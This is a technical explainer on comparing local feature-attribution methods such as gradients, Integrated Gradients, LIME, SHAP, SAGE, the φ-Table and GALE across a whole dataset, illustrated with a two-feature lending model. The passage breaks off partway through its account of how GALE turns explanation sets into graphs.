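# Comparing local explanation methods across a whole dataset

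## Why attributions made one observation at a time are hard to compare

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's predictions by giving each input a score. For example, a bank may have a model that turns an applicant's income, savings and repayment history into one number for creditworthiness. If the model is a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, nobody can tell from its parameters why a particular applicant got a low number. An attribution method takes the model and that one applicant's data and returns a score for each of the three inputs.

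Attributions for a single observation can expose faults that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. The attributions for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

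Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and two methods applied to the same prediction often return different lists of feature attributions. A user with one model and ten thousand applicants needs a way to judge the methods over all ten thousand, which these lists do not provide. A model with only two features is enough to show why.

### Terms

An *attribution* is the vector of scores that explains a single prediction. For a model $f$ with $d$ features and an observation $x$, it is $\phi(f,x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, usually with one score per feature. An *attribution method* is any procedure that takes a model and an observation and returns such a vector.

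An explanation of one prediction is *local*, and an explanation of the model's behaviour as a whole is *global*. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) uses the terms in roughly this way, as does most of the literature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) instead calls an attribution "local" if it describes the effect of a tiny change to the input and "global" if it describes a feature's effect relative to a reference point, so a "global attribution" in that paper still explains one prediction.

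Attribution methods measure each feature's contribution against a reference point called the *baseline*, which is an input or a distribution of inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a baseline in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They argue that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent, and that a network needs a specific input to represent that absence. For object recognition, they use a black image.

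Applying one method to every observation in a dataset produces an *explanation set*. For ten thousand applicants with twenty features each, the explanation set is ten thousand points in twenty dimensions. Comparing two methods over the whole dataset means comparing two of these sets.

### The methods, on one small model

A lender scores applicants with $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, each divided by its average over all applicants. Both features therefore average 1, and an average applicant scores 4. Applicant A, at $(0.1, 2)$, has a tenth of the average income and twice the average savings, and scores 2.3. Applicant B, at $(2, 0.1)$, has the two values swapped and scores 6.1.

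The cheapest method is the *plain gradient*, the slope of the model's output in each feature at the observation:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used the gradient of a predicted class probability as an "explanation vector". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear score, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. One backward pass computes all the derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues then keep only their absolute values, which discards the direction of each effect. For the lender's model, the gradient is $(3, 1)$ for every applicant, including A and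 B.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presents gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. The baseline is therefore zero, although the formula doesn't show it. The product is $(0.3, 2)$ for applicant A and $(6, 0.1)$ for applicant B. Ancona and colleagues show how much the multiplication can matter by modelling the capital, in ten years, of someone who has put $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient, $(1.05, 10)$, is larger for the second investment, which is where the next dollar should go. Gradient times input, $(105{,}000,\ 10{,}000)$, is larger for the first, which is where most of the capital comes from.

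*Integrated Gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, makes the baseline $x'$ explicit:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the observation, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance each feature moves. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is called completeness. Averaging along a path also avoids a problem with the plain gradient. If a one-feature model rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, as if the feature were irrelevant. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 assigns the feature the full change of 1. The lender's model has the same slope everywhere, so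 each score is the feature's slope times its distance from the baseline. Applicant A gets $(0.3, 2)$ from a baseline of zero and $(-2.7, 1)$ from the average applicant.

*SmoothGrad* averages gradients over noisy copies of the observation:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input because the gradients of image networks look noisy. When they changed an image too slightly for a person to notice, the gradient for a single pixel still varied sharply, so a local average seemed more meaningful than the value at any one point. On the lender's model, adding noise changes nothing, and the result is again $(3, 1)$. However, the name SmoothGrad is used for more than one quantity. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in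 their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the method with absolute values inside the average. They point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the absolute version is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

*LIME*, from Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no gradients at all. It fits a simple model $g$ that imitates $f$ near the observation:

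$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The algorithm draws random perturbed copies of the observation, runs the original model on each, and weights each copy by its closeness to the observation, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood. It then fits $g$, typically a linear model restricted to a few features, by weighted regression. $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ in imitating the original model, $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and the coefficients of $g$ are the scores. LIME perturbs a text or an image by switching words or patches of pixels on and off.

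LIME's output for applicant A depends on how one sets up these perturbations. If $g$ uses the raw values of income and savings, an unpenalised fit recovers $(3, 1)$. If $g$ uses two on-off switches $z_1$ and $z_2$, and "off" replaces a feature with zero, the lender's score becomes exactly $0.3z_1 + 2z_2$ and the fit returns $(0.3, 2)$. If "off" replaces it with the average value, the score is $4 - 2.7z_1 + z_2$ and the fit returns $(-2.7, 1)$. The standard implementations differ in a similar way. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that on a linear model the default version for tables gives scores proportional to the model's coefficients. For documents, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that each word's score is instead its coefficient times its value in that document, multiplied by a constant of about 1.36 at the default settings.

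*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the group $S$ are known. A feature's score is the change it makes on joining, averaged over every order in which the $d$ features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

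where $N$ is the set of all features. For applicant A, let an unknown feature take its average value. With nothing known the output is 4, with income alone it is $0.3 + 1 = 1.3$, with savings alone it is $3 + 2 = 5$, and with both it is 2.3. Income lowers the output by 2.7 if it arrives first (from 4 to 1.3) and by 2.7 if it arrives second (from 5 to 2.3). Savings raise it by 1 either way. The Shapley values are $(-2.7, 1)$, and they add up to the gap of $-1.7$ between this applicant and the average one. The same steps give applicant B $(3, -0.9)$.

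Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the rule into SHAP, now one of the most popular attribution methods. They showed that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of per-feature effects, and that among explanations of this form only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing these values exactly requires $v$ for every group of features, about a million groups for twenty features, so their Kernel SHAP algorithm estimates them by weighted regression on a sample of groups.

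The theorem does not specify $v$. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the known features, and then often assume that the features are independent so that it can be computed. Suppose instead that when either income or savings is one unit above its average, the other is expected to be half a unit above its own, and likewise below. Knowing applicant A's income then lowers the expected savings to 0.55, and knowing the savings raises the expected income to 1.5. The Shapley values change from $(-2.7, 1)$ to $(-3.675, 1.975)$, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

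With independent features and no penalty terms, the results line up as follows.

| Method | Applicant A (0.1, 2) | Applicant B (2, 0.1) | The scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | nothing in particular |
| Gradient times input; Integrated Gradients from zero | (0.3, 2) | (6, 0.1) | the applicant's score |
| Shapley values against the average; Integrated Gradients from the average | (-2.7, 1) | (3, -0.9) | the applicant's score minus the average applicant's |

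Every row is correct by its own definition, but a reader who sees only the vectors would find it hard to believe that they describe the same model. The gradient ranks income first for applicant A, whose score would rise by 3 points with one more unit of income. Gradient times input ranks savings first and attributes only 0.3 of A's 2.3 points to income. The Shapley values rank income first again, but with a minus sign, because income leaves A 2.7 points worse off than an average applicant. The kind of disagreement also changes from one observation to the next. For applicant B, all three methods rank income first but disagree about savings, which count slightly in B's favour or clearly against B, depending on the method.

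The methods in the table disagree more on nonlinear models than on linear ones. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and three related methods give the same attributions on linear models when the baseline is zero. But for the nonlinear function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values attribute half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

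### Why the scores share no frame of reference

Attribution methods can differ in their units. A gradient is a rate, in points of output per unit of the feature, while gradient times input and Shapley values are amounts, in points of output. If the lender starts recording income in tenths of the average, the model becomes $0.3x_1 + x_2$. Every applicant keeps the same prediction, but the gradient is now $(0.3, 1)$, so savings ranks first. Gradient times input and Shapley values do not change. Scaling each vector so that its largest entry has size 1 gives them all the same range but not the same meaning. Applicant A then has roughly $(1, 0.33)$ from the gradient, $(0.15, 1)$ from gradient times input and $(-1, 0.37)$ from Shapley values. The methods can also explain different outputs. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate a network's raw class score, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues typically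 explain a class probability. Sometimes the vectors also differ in length, because LIME scores a few dozen patches of an image while a gradient method scores every pixel.

Baselines are harder to reconcile, since each one compares the input with a different reference point. In the lender's case, gradient times input exceeds the Shapley values by exactly $(3, 1)$ for every applicant, so the two sets of explanations form the same cloud of points, shifted, and often have opposite signs. With other models, a new baseline does more than shift the cloud. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, where Integrated Gradients gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ from a baseline of $(1, 0)$. A baseline of zero can also hide relevant features. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black pixels have the value 0, multiplying by the input can never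 highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly.

Attributions are also hard to compare because a model's slope can change from one observation to the next. The lender's model has the same slope everywhere, but if it were $x_1 x_2$ instead, the gradient would be $(2, 0.1)$ for applicant A and $(0.1, 2)$ for applicant B. The method uses a new neighbourhood for each observation, and a score in one neighbourhood carries no information about the next. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this for LIME, noting that features that matter for the model overall may not matter near a given observation, and vice versa. The size of the neighbourhood also varies by method. A gradient describes an infinitesimal one, SmoothGrad and LIME have a width that the user sets, and Integrated Gradients covers the whole line back to the baseline.

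Shapley values, however, do draw on the whole dataset. Each score in the bottom row of the table depends on the average applicant. *VARSHAP* (2025) criticises this, arguing that SHAP doesn't fully capture the model's local behaviour because it fills in absent features from their distribution over the entire dataset. A dataset-wide baseline gives one method's scores for different applicants a common reference point, but it doesn't make them comparable with scores from a method that uses a different baseline or none.

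Several methods also use random samples, so their results differ from run to run. LIME samples perturbed copies, SmoothGrad samples noise, and Kernel SHAP samples groups of features. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust" to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight, but *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* found a visible spread in each word's score across 100 runs of 5,000 samples each. More samples shrink the spread. For one common way of estimating Shapley values, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. But each sample requires a run of the model, and a whole dataset needs these runs for every observation. Some of the distance between two sets of explanations may therefore be due to chance.

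Attributions also depend on each method's settings. SmoothGrad needs a noise level and a number of samples. Smilkov and colleagues found by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and about 50 samples worked well on their network, but the ideal noise level depends on the image, so no single setting is best across a dataset. LIME needs a neighbourhood width, a number of features to keep and a definition of what it means for a feature to be "off". *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), another paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, shows mathematically that LIME works well on linear models, where its scores are proportional to the gradient, but that poor parameter choices can make it miss important features. Settings can even turn one method into another. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one drops the penalty and replaces LIME's weights, which they call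 heuristic, with a particular formula, so comparing LIME with SHAP is partly comparing two weighting schemes.

Most models and data have no known right answer, so we can't settle the comparison by measuring each method's distance from it. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for their maps, so they looked at a random sample of 200 images. Ancona and colleagues object to that kind of inspection because people favour explanations close to what they already expect over ones that reflect what the network does. Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from damage done by altering the data, so they turned to axioms. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the original claim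 that the axioms single out Integrated Gradients, and offers four other sets of axioms that do so within a class of methods.

The ground truth for attributions can be missing even when the model is transparent. Anyone can read the two coefficients of the lender's model, yet the three rows of the table still differ. Theoretical work that uses linear models as a check runs into the same ambiguity. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) treats scores proportional to the model's weights as a sanity check, which $(3, 1)$ passes. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* calls it desirable for a word's score to equal its weight times its value, which here would be $(0.3, 2)$. Both positions are reasonable, but they rank applicant A's features in opposite orders. Determining the correct attribution therefore requires specifying what the scores are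 supposed to measure, as well as knowing the model.

### Two questions, and what they are not

In *MOUNTAINEER*, a paper on a visual tool for comparing explanations, Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues (2024) observe that attribution methods work on different scales, often involve chance, and treat every observation individually, "devoid of a global point of view". They therefore ask how to evaluate local explanations and compare techniques at a global level, and how to determine which explanations in a given set suit the problem at hand.

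A method might do best on a dataset-wide measure and still be the wrong choice for a lender who must tell an applicant why the application failed. For that purpose, a comparison with the average applicant is probably more useful than the model's local slope. The practitioners who advised Solunke and colleagues wanted to see the methods across the whole dataset and also to compare attributions within smaller regions of interest.

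Comparing methods at a global level is also a different task from explaining a model globally, although both start with the same attributions. A comparison keeps the model fixed and describes how the methods differ, while a global explanation uses one method to describe the model. Ribeiro and colleagues build a global explanation by choosing a small set of representative observations and showing their LIME explanations. Carrillo and colleagues describe moving gradually from explaining single instances to explaining groups of instances and then the whole model.

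Methods can agree as global explanations and still disagree about a single applicant. Averaged over applicants A and B, the absolute scores for income and savings are $(3, 1)$ for the gradient, $(3.15, 1.05)$ for gradient times input, and $(2.85, 0.95)$ for the Shapley values. All three methods give income exactly three times the weight of savings, so they are practically interchangeable as global explanations of the lender's model, even though their scores for applicant A conflict in order and sign.

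Researchers have answered the two questions in six ways. To compare methods at a global level, some average each method's attributions into a single profile of feature importance and compare the profiles; *φ-Table* (2025) describes averaged absolute scores as the common format for SHAP. Others compare the shape of whole sets of explanations, an approach *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (2022) developed partly to handle attributions of different lengths and scales. Researchers can also compare how much each method's explanations vary across the dataset, or test every explanation against the model's behaviour and average the test scores. To choose a suitable method, some decide which quantity the scores should measure and use the method that computes it. Others start with a particular problem and the people who have to solve it, and look for the method that serves them.

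## Averaging attributions into one profile per method

The most common way to summarise an explanation set is to average the size of each feature's scores. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the score of feature $j$ for observation $i$, and the dataset has $m$ observations, the *mean absolute attribution* of the feature is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\phi_{ij}|$$

The values of $I_j$ for all features form the method's *profile*. For ten thousand applicants with twenty features each, the profile reduces 200,000 scores to twenty. To compare two methods, an analyst ranks the features by $I_j$ under each and checks how well the rankings match.

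Averaging is a reasonable way to find which features a model relies on most, because that question is about the whole dataset. Absolute values are necessary because signed scores often cancel. Shapley values compare each applicant with the average one, so in the lender's model the scores for above-average and below-average incomes sum to exactly zero. Dividing a profile by its total turns it into shares, which removes differences in overall scale between methods. A gradient's shares still depend on the units of each feature.

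Averaging is also easy and familiar. Once the attributions exist, it takes one line of code in the Python package SHAP. The package's documentation page *bar plot* gives the mean absolute value as the standard measure of global importance. InterpretML, another Python package, uses the same default for feature importance in its own interpretable models. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent scientific papers that rely on mean absolute SHAP values. One used them to pick the top 20 of 48 medical variables for predicting physiological age, and another to pick 4 of 32 variables in wastewater treatment for closer study.

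Profiles from different methods sometimes match closely. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports mean correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 on five datasets between the feature rankings from its own way of splitting up a model's output and those from SHAP estimators. It adds that this agreement doesn't establish that the local attributions are equivalent or accurate.

Other comparisons give less clear results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and explained it with SHAP on 100 test cases and LIME on 50. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.43, so they agreed on about 71% of pairs. With so few features, that much agreement could easily be chance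 ($p = 0.18$).

Two profiles can differ without either method being wrong. Suppose that half the lender's applicants have an income of 0.9 and half 1.1, while half have savings of 0 and half 2. Both features still average 1. The profile for income and savings is $(3, 1)$ under gradient times input but $(0.3, 1)$ under Shapley values, because incomes are much closer to their average than savings are. The methods rank the two features in opposite orders, and each ranking is correct for its method's baseline.

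### What the average leaves out

Taking absolute values discards the direction of an effect, and averaging then hides how the effect varies from person to person. The following example has four features scored for 100 people.

| Feature | Scores | Mean | Mean absolute value | Largest absolute value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1 for 50 people, -1 for 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | +1 for everybody | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
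| R | 10 for one person, 0 for the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| S | 0.2 for everybody | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Features P and Q tie in the profile, although Q always raises the prediction and P lowers it half the time. R comes last, below S, even though it has by far the largest effect on any one person. Two methods can therefore have identical profiles even if one gives a feature an attribution of 0.1 for everybody and the other gives it 10 for one person in a hundred and 0 for everyone else.

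SHAP's documentation page *beeswarm plot* notes that the default feature order emphasises broad average impact over rare but large impacts, and offers ordering by largest absolute value as an alternative. InterpretML's documentation page *Group Importances* gives an example on a diabetes dataset, using a model that adds up one curve per feature plus a few interactions. By average contribution, body mass index (17.3) and a blood measurement called s5 (17.1) are nearly tied. By the difference between the highest and lowest points of each curve, body mass index leads s5 by 99.2 to 63.6, and sex falls from fourth place to seventh.

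The loss of direction shows up in real data too. In Pratama and Tseng's loan model, the attribution for income had its more common sign in only 53% of cases. A steady effect could produce this split, though they treat it as a sign of instability. If every rise in income lowered the predicted risk, Shapley values would still be negative for higher earners and positive for lower earners, and the split could easily be about even. To tell a steady effect from an erratic one, an analyst has to plot the scores against the applicants' incomes, and a profile doesn't contain that information.

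How much information averaging loses depends on what the average is used for. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP scores for a language model's internal features on 100 sentences, by switching features off and measuring the effect. Scores computed for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effect better than dataset-wide averages did. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence. In this experiment, averaging mainly lost information about direction.

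A low average can also mislead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features, with all the data lying on a ring, in which the SHAP value of the first feature is zero at every data point even though the function depends on it. The usual form of SHAP fills in a missing feature with values from other observations, which creates combinations that never occur in the data. The function's values at those points can cancel the feature's real effect. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately, computing the SHAP values on the shuffled rows, and then averaging. They prove that a small average then justifies dropping the feature, even when the values come from the approximate Kernel SHAP algorithm.

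Noise causes the opposite error. If a feature's true score is zero but a sampling-based method estimates it with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1, its mean absolute attribution will be about 0.08. Adding observations doesn't help, because absolute errors don't cancel. Comparing the profiles of a noisy method and an exact one therefore overstates the weight the noisy method gives to irrelevant features.

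### Four summaries of the same scores

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues studied in *Summarize with Caution* how much the choice of summary matters to the people who use it. They took all their scores from SHAP and varied only the statistic that turned those scores into a ranking, so they did not compare attribution methods.

They began in the summer of 2020 by interviewing ten machine-learning developers from fields such as medicine, finance and retail, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten used mean absolute rankings in their work, for instance to check that a model relied on sensible features or to explain it to colleagues. Several already knew of the drawbacks, including the problem with rare but influential features.

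The researchers then compared the mean absolute value with three other statistics. The *range* is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest scores. The *typical range* is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which excludes extreme scores. The *frequency in the top three* is the share of observations in which the feature's absolute score is among the three largest.

One of their two models predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because of a few extreme cases. Capital gain ranked third, with a mean absolute score of 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. The other model predicted the risk of death from health-survey data. Red and white blood cell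 counts both had a large range, but only the white count also ranked highly by typical range, so the white count probably mattered for a larger group of patients.

Seven of the ten developers returned for an interview of about an hour. Each worked through a notebook with the usual SHAP ranking and plots of the individual scores, then a second that added rankings by the other three statistics. Four saw the census model, and three, who regularly worked with medical data, saw the health model. With each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it.

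Three participants looked for features that ranked highly on every list, and became more confident about those. Five investigated where the lists disagreed. One of them traced capital gain's high average to outliers. Another participant, following up a feature from the top-three list, found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values. Overall, participants became less certain about the model. One said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Participants also worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in everyday work.

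Okeson and colleagues wanted to reduce overconfidence, so they count the added uncertainty as a success. The evidence for that is weak. Only seven experienced users took part, and all of them saw the standard ranking first, so some of their doubts may have come from looking at the model a second time. The study also didn't measure whether their descriptions of the model became more accurate. The shifts in the rankings between statistics don't depend on the interviews, however, and they matter for any comparison of methods, because two methods may agree under one statistic and disagree under another.

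No single statistic in the study can safely replace the mean. In the table above, the range is zero for Q, which adds 1 to everyone's prediction, and the typical range would also be zero for R. An analyst who compares methods by several statistics will miss less, but still has to decide which differences matter.

### SAGE: credit for accuracy

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a different global profile called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). Instead of averaging explanations of individual predictions, SAGE divides up the model's accuracy over the whole dataset. It starts by measuring how much a group of features $S$ reduces the model's error:

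$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), $f_S(X_S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average prediction. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to $v$, so the scores add up to the total reduction in error.

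In the lender's model, SAGE values differ from a mean absolute profile. Suppose income and savings are independent, with the same distribution and a variance of 1, and the loss is squared error. If the true outcome is exactly $3x_1 + x_2$, predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 10. Knowing income removes 9 of that and knowing savings removes 1, in either order, so the SAGE values are $(9, 1)$. Mean absolute Shapley values would have a ratio of 3 to 1.

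Suppose the true outcome is instead $3 + x_2$, so income is irrelevant and the model should not use it. The average prediction has an error of 1, while the full model has an error of 9. SAGE gives income $-9$ and savings $1$. The mean absolute profile is still 3 to 1 in favour of income, because the model hasn't changed. SAGE measures whether a feature makes the model more accurate, which a profile of the model's outputs cannot show.

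SAGE also needs absolute values less. Covert and colleagues show that a SAGE value equals the signed average of SHAP values computed on the loss for each observation, where a positive sign means the feature reduced the error. Calculating it that way is slow, so their algorithm samples observations and feature orders directly. This took two to four orders of magnitude fewer model evaluations in their tests, and it also gives confidence intervals.

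To test the scores, the researchers drew several thousand groups of features for each of five datasets, retrained a model on each group, and correlated its performance with the total importance of the features in the group. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and the second highest on the other two. Its lead over a simple permutation test, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, was small (0.994 against 0.992 on bank marketing data, for example). The experiment didn't include mean absolute SHAP, so it doesn't show how much SAGE improves on common practice. SAGE gave a more distinctive result when the researchers deliberately corrupted the bank data by shifting the month by one. The SAGE value for that feature dropped sharply, which pointed to the source of the model's errors.

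In practice, the algorithm fills in missing features without using their correlation with the known ones. This can produce unrealistic combinations, and two perfectly correlated features may receive unequal credit, even though they would receive equal credit under the exact definition.

SAGE does little to help someone choose between attribution methods, because it produces one profile for the model and no explanations of individual predictions. An analyst could treat that profile as a reference and prefer the method that comes closest to it, but this would penalise a method for correctly showing that a bad model relies on an irrelevant feature. Computing SAGE with the model's output in place of the true outcome $Y$ avoids that problem. But in the example above, squared error would still give a ratio of 9 to 1 where exact Shapley values give 3 to 1, so a method that differs from the reference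 isn't necessarily wrong.

### The φ-Table: direction and reliability

The *φ-Table* keeps the mean absolute SHAP ranking and adds what a ranking lacks. It first selects the $k$ features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output, rather than the true outcome, from those features:

$$\hat f_i = b_0 + b_1 s_{i1} + \dots + b_k s_{ik}$$

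where $\hat f_i$ is the regression's estimate of the model's output for observation $i$ and $s_{ij}$ the value of the $j$-th selected feature, both on a standardised scale. The sign of each coefficient $b_j$ gives a direction, and a confidence interval shows how certain that direction is. *Fidelity* is the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces. *Stability* measures how little the coefficients change when the regression is refitted to random resamples of the data, with 1 meaning no change.

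A feature can rank first in importance yet have no overall direction. An example is $f = (x_1^2 - 1) + x_2$, where the features are independent and standard normal. The mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.97 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks first. But its regression coefficient is zero, because the output rises equally whether $x_1$ moves up or down from zero.

In the paper's example on California house prices, average household occupancy similarly ranks second by SHAP, but its coefficient is $-0.028$, with a 95% interval from $-0.122$ to $0.066$, and its stability is only 0.15. Median income ranks first, with a coefficient of 0.78 and a stability of 0.99. The ranking alone doesn't show that occupancy lacks a clear direction. Across seven datasets, the share of top features without a clear direction ranged from zero, for aerofoil noise and power-plant output, to 36% for bicycle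 rentals, where fidelity was also lowest at 0.40. High fidelity doesn't guarantee stable coefficients, because the same effect can be split among correlated features in many ways.

The table can show whether an income effect runs steadily in one direction or depends on other features, even if the SHAP scores have equally mixed signs in both cases. It can still miss rare effects, because a feature like R, worth 10 for one person in a hundred, may not reach the top $k$ and so never enter the regression. The p-values and intervals also don't account for selecting the features with the same data. The experiments cover only SHAP and models that predict a number from tabular data.

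The main limitation for choosing between methods is that the regression uses the model's output, not the attributions. If SHAP and LIME select the same five features, they get identical coefficients, fidelity and stability, even if their scores for individual applicants differ greatly. If they select different features, one could prefer the set with higher fidelity. This would favor the method whose features best support a linear summary of the model, and it could penalize a method that correctly picks out a feature like $x_1$ above.

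## Comparing the shape of whole sets of explanations

A profile has one number per feature, so it can't show that a method explains some applicants' predictions mainly by income and others' by savings. The explanation set contains that information because each applicant's attribution is a separate point in it. However, two explanation sets are hard to compare point by point when the methods use different units and baselines, or return vectors of different lengths. *GALE* (short for "globally assessing local explanations"; Xenopoulos, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compares the shapes of the two sets instead. It reduces each set to a small graph and measures the distance between the graphs.

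GALE uses topological data analysis, which describes data by properties such as how many separate pieces it forms and whether it has holes. These properties don't depend on scale, so a cloud of attributions with a hole still has one after every score doubles.

*Topological Representations of Local Explanations*, a longer version of the GALE paper, gives two reasons against a simpler approach, which is to cluster each explanation set and check whether two methods group the same applicants together. Attributions often don't fall into clear clusters, and the comparison would ignore the model's predictions, which the attributions explain.

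### From attributions to a graph

GALE applies to models that sort observations into two classes and output the probability $P(x)$ of one of them, such as the probability that an applicant will repay. The analyst first runs an attribution method $E$ on every observation to get the explanation set. An algorithm called Mapper, which Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson published in 2007, then turns the set into a graph. Mapper organises the points by a single number for each, called the *lens*. GALE uses the predicted probability of the observation that the attribution explains:

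$$f(E(x)) = P(x)$$

Mapper then does the following:

1. It cuts the range of the lens into overlapping intervals.
2. Within each interval, it clusters the observations by their attributions.
3. It draws one node for each cluster.
4. It links two nodes if their clusters have at least one observation in common.

Two applicants therefore share a node if the model gives them similar probabilities and the method gives them similar explanations. Because the intervals overlap, some applicants belong to two clusters, and those two clusters are linked.

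For example, suppose a method returns these attributions for eight applicants.

| Applicant | Predicted probability | Income score | Savings score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the intervals are 0 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 1, and the clustering joins any two points less than 1.2 apart. Applicants 1, 2 and 3 fall in the lowest interval and form one cluster, because applicant 1 is at distance 1 from each of the other two. The middle interval contains applicants 2 to 7. Without applicant 1 to connect them, applicants 2 and 3 are in different clusters. One cluster contains applicants 2, 4 and 6, whose income score is higher, and the other contains 3, 5 and 7, whose savings score is higher. In the highest interval, applicants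 6, 7 and 8 form one cluster.

The graph is a ring of four nodes. The ring shows that the method explains mid-range predictions in two distinct ways, which merge at low and high probabilities. A mean absolute profile would give income and savings equal weight and would not show that there are two kinds of explanation.

### From two graphs to one distance

GALE next records the components and loops of each graph, and the range of probabilities that each one covers. Each node's value is the mean predicted probability of its members. In the example, the values are 0.3 for the lowest node, 0.5 for both middle nodes and 0.7 for the highest.

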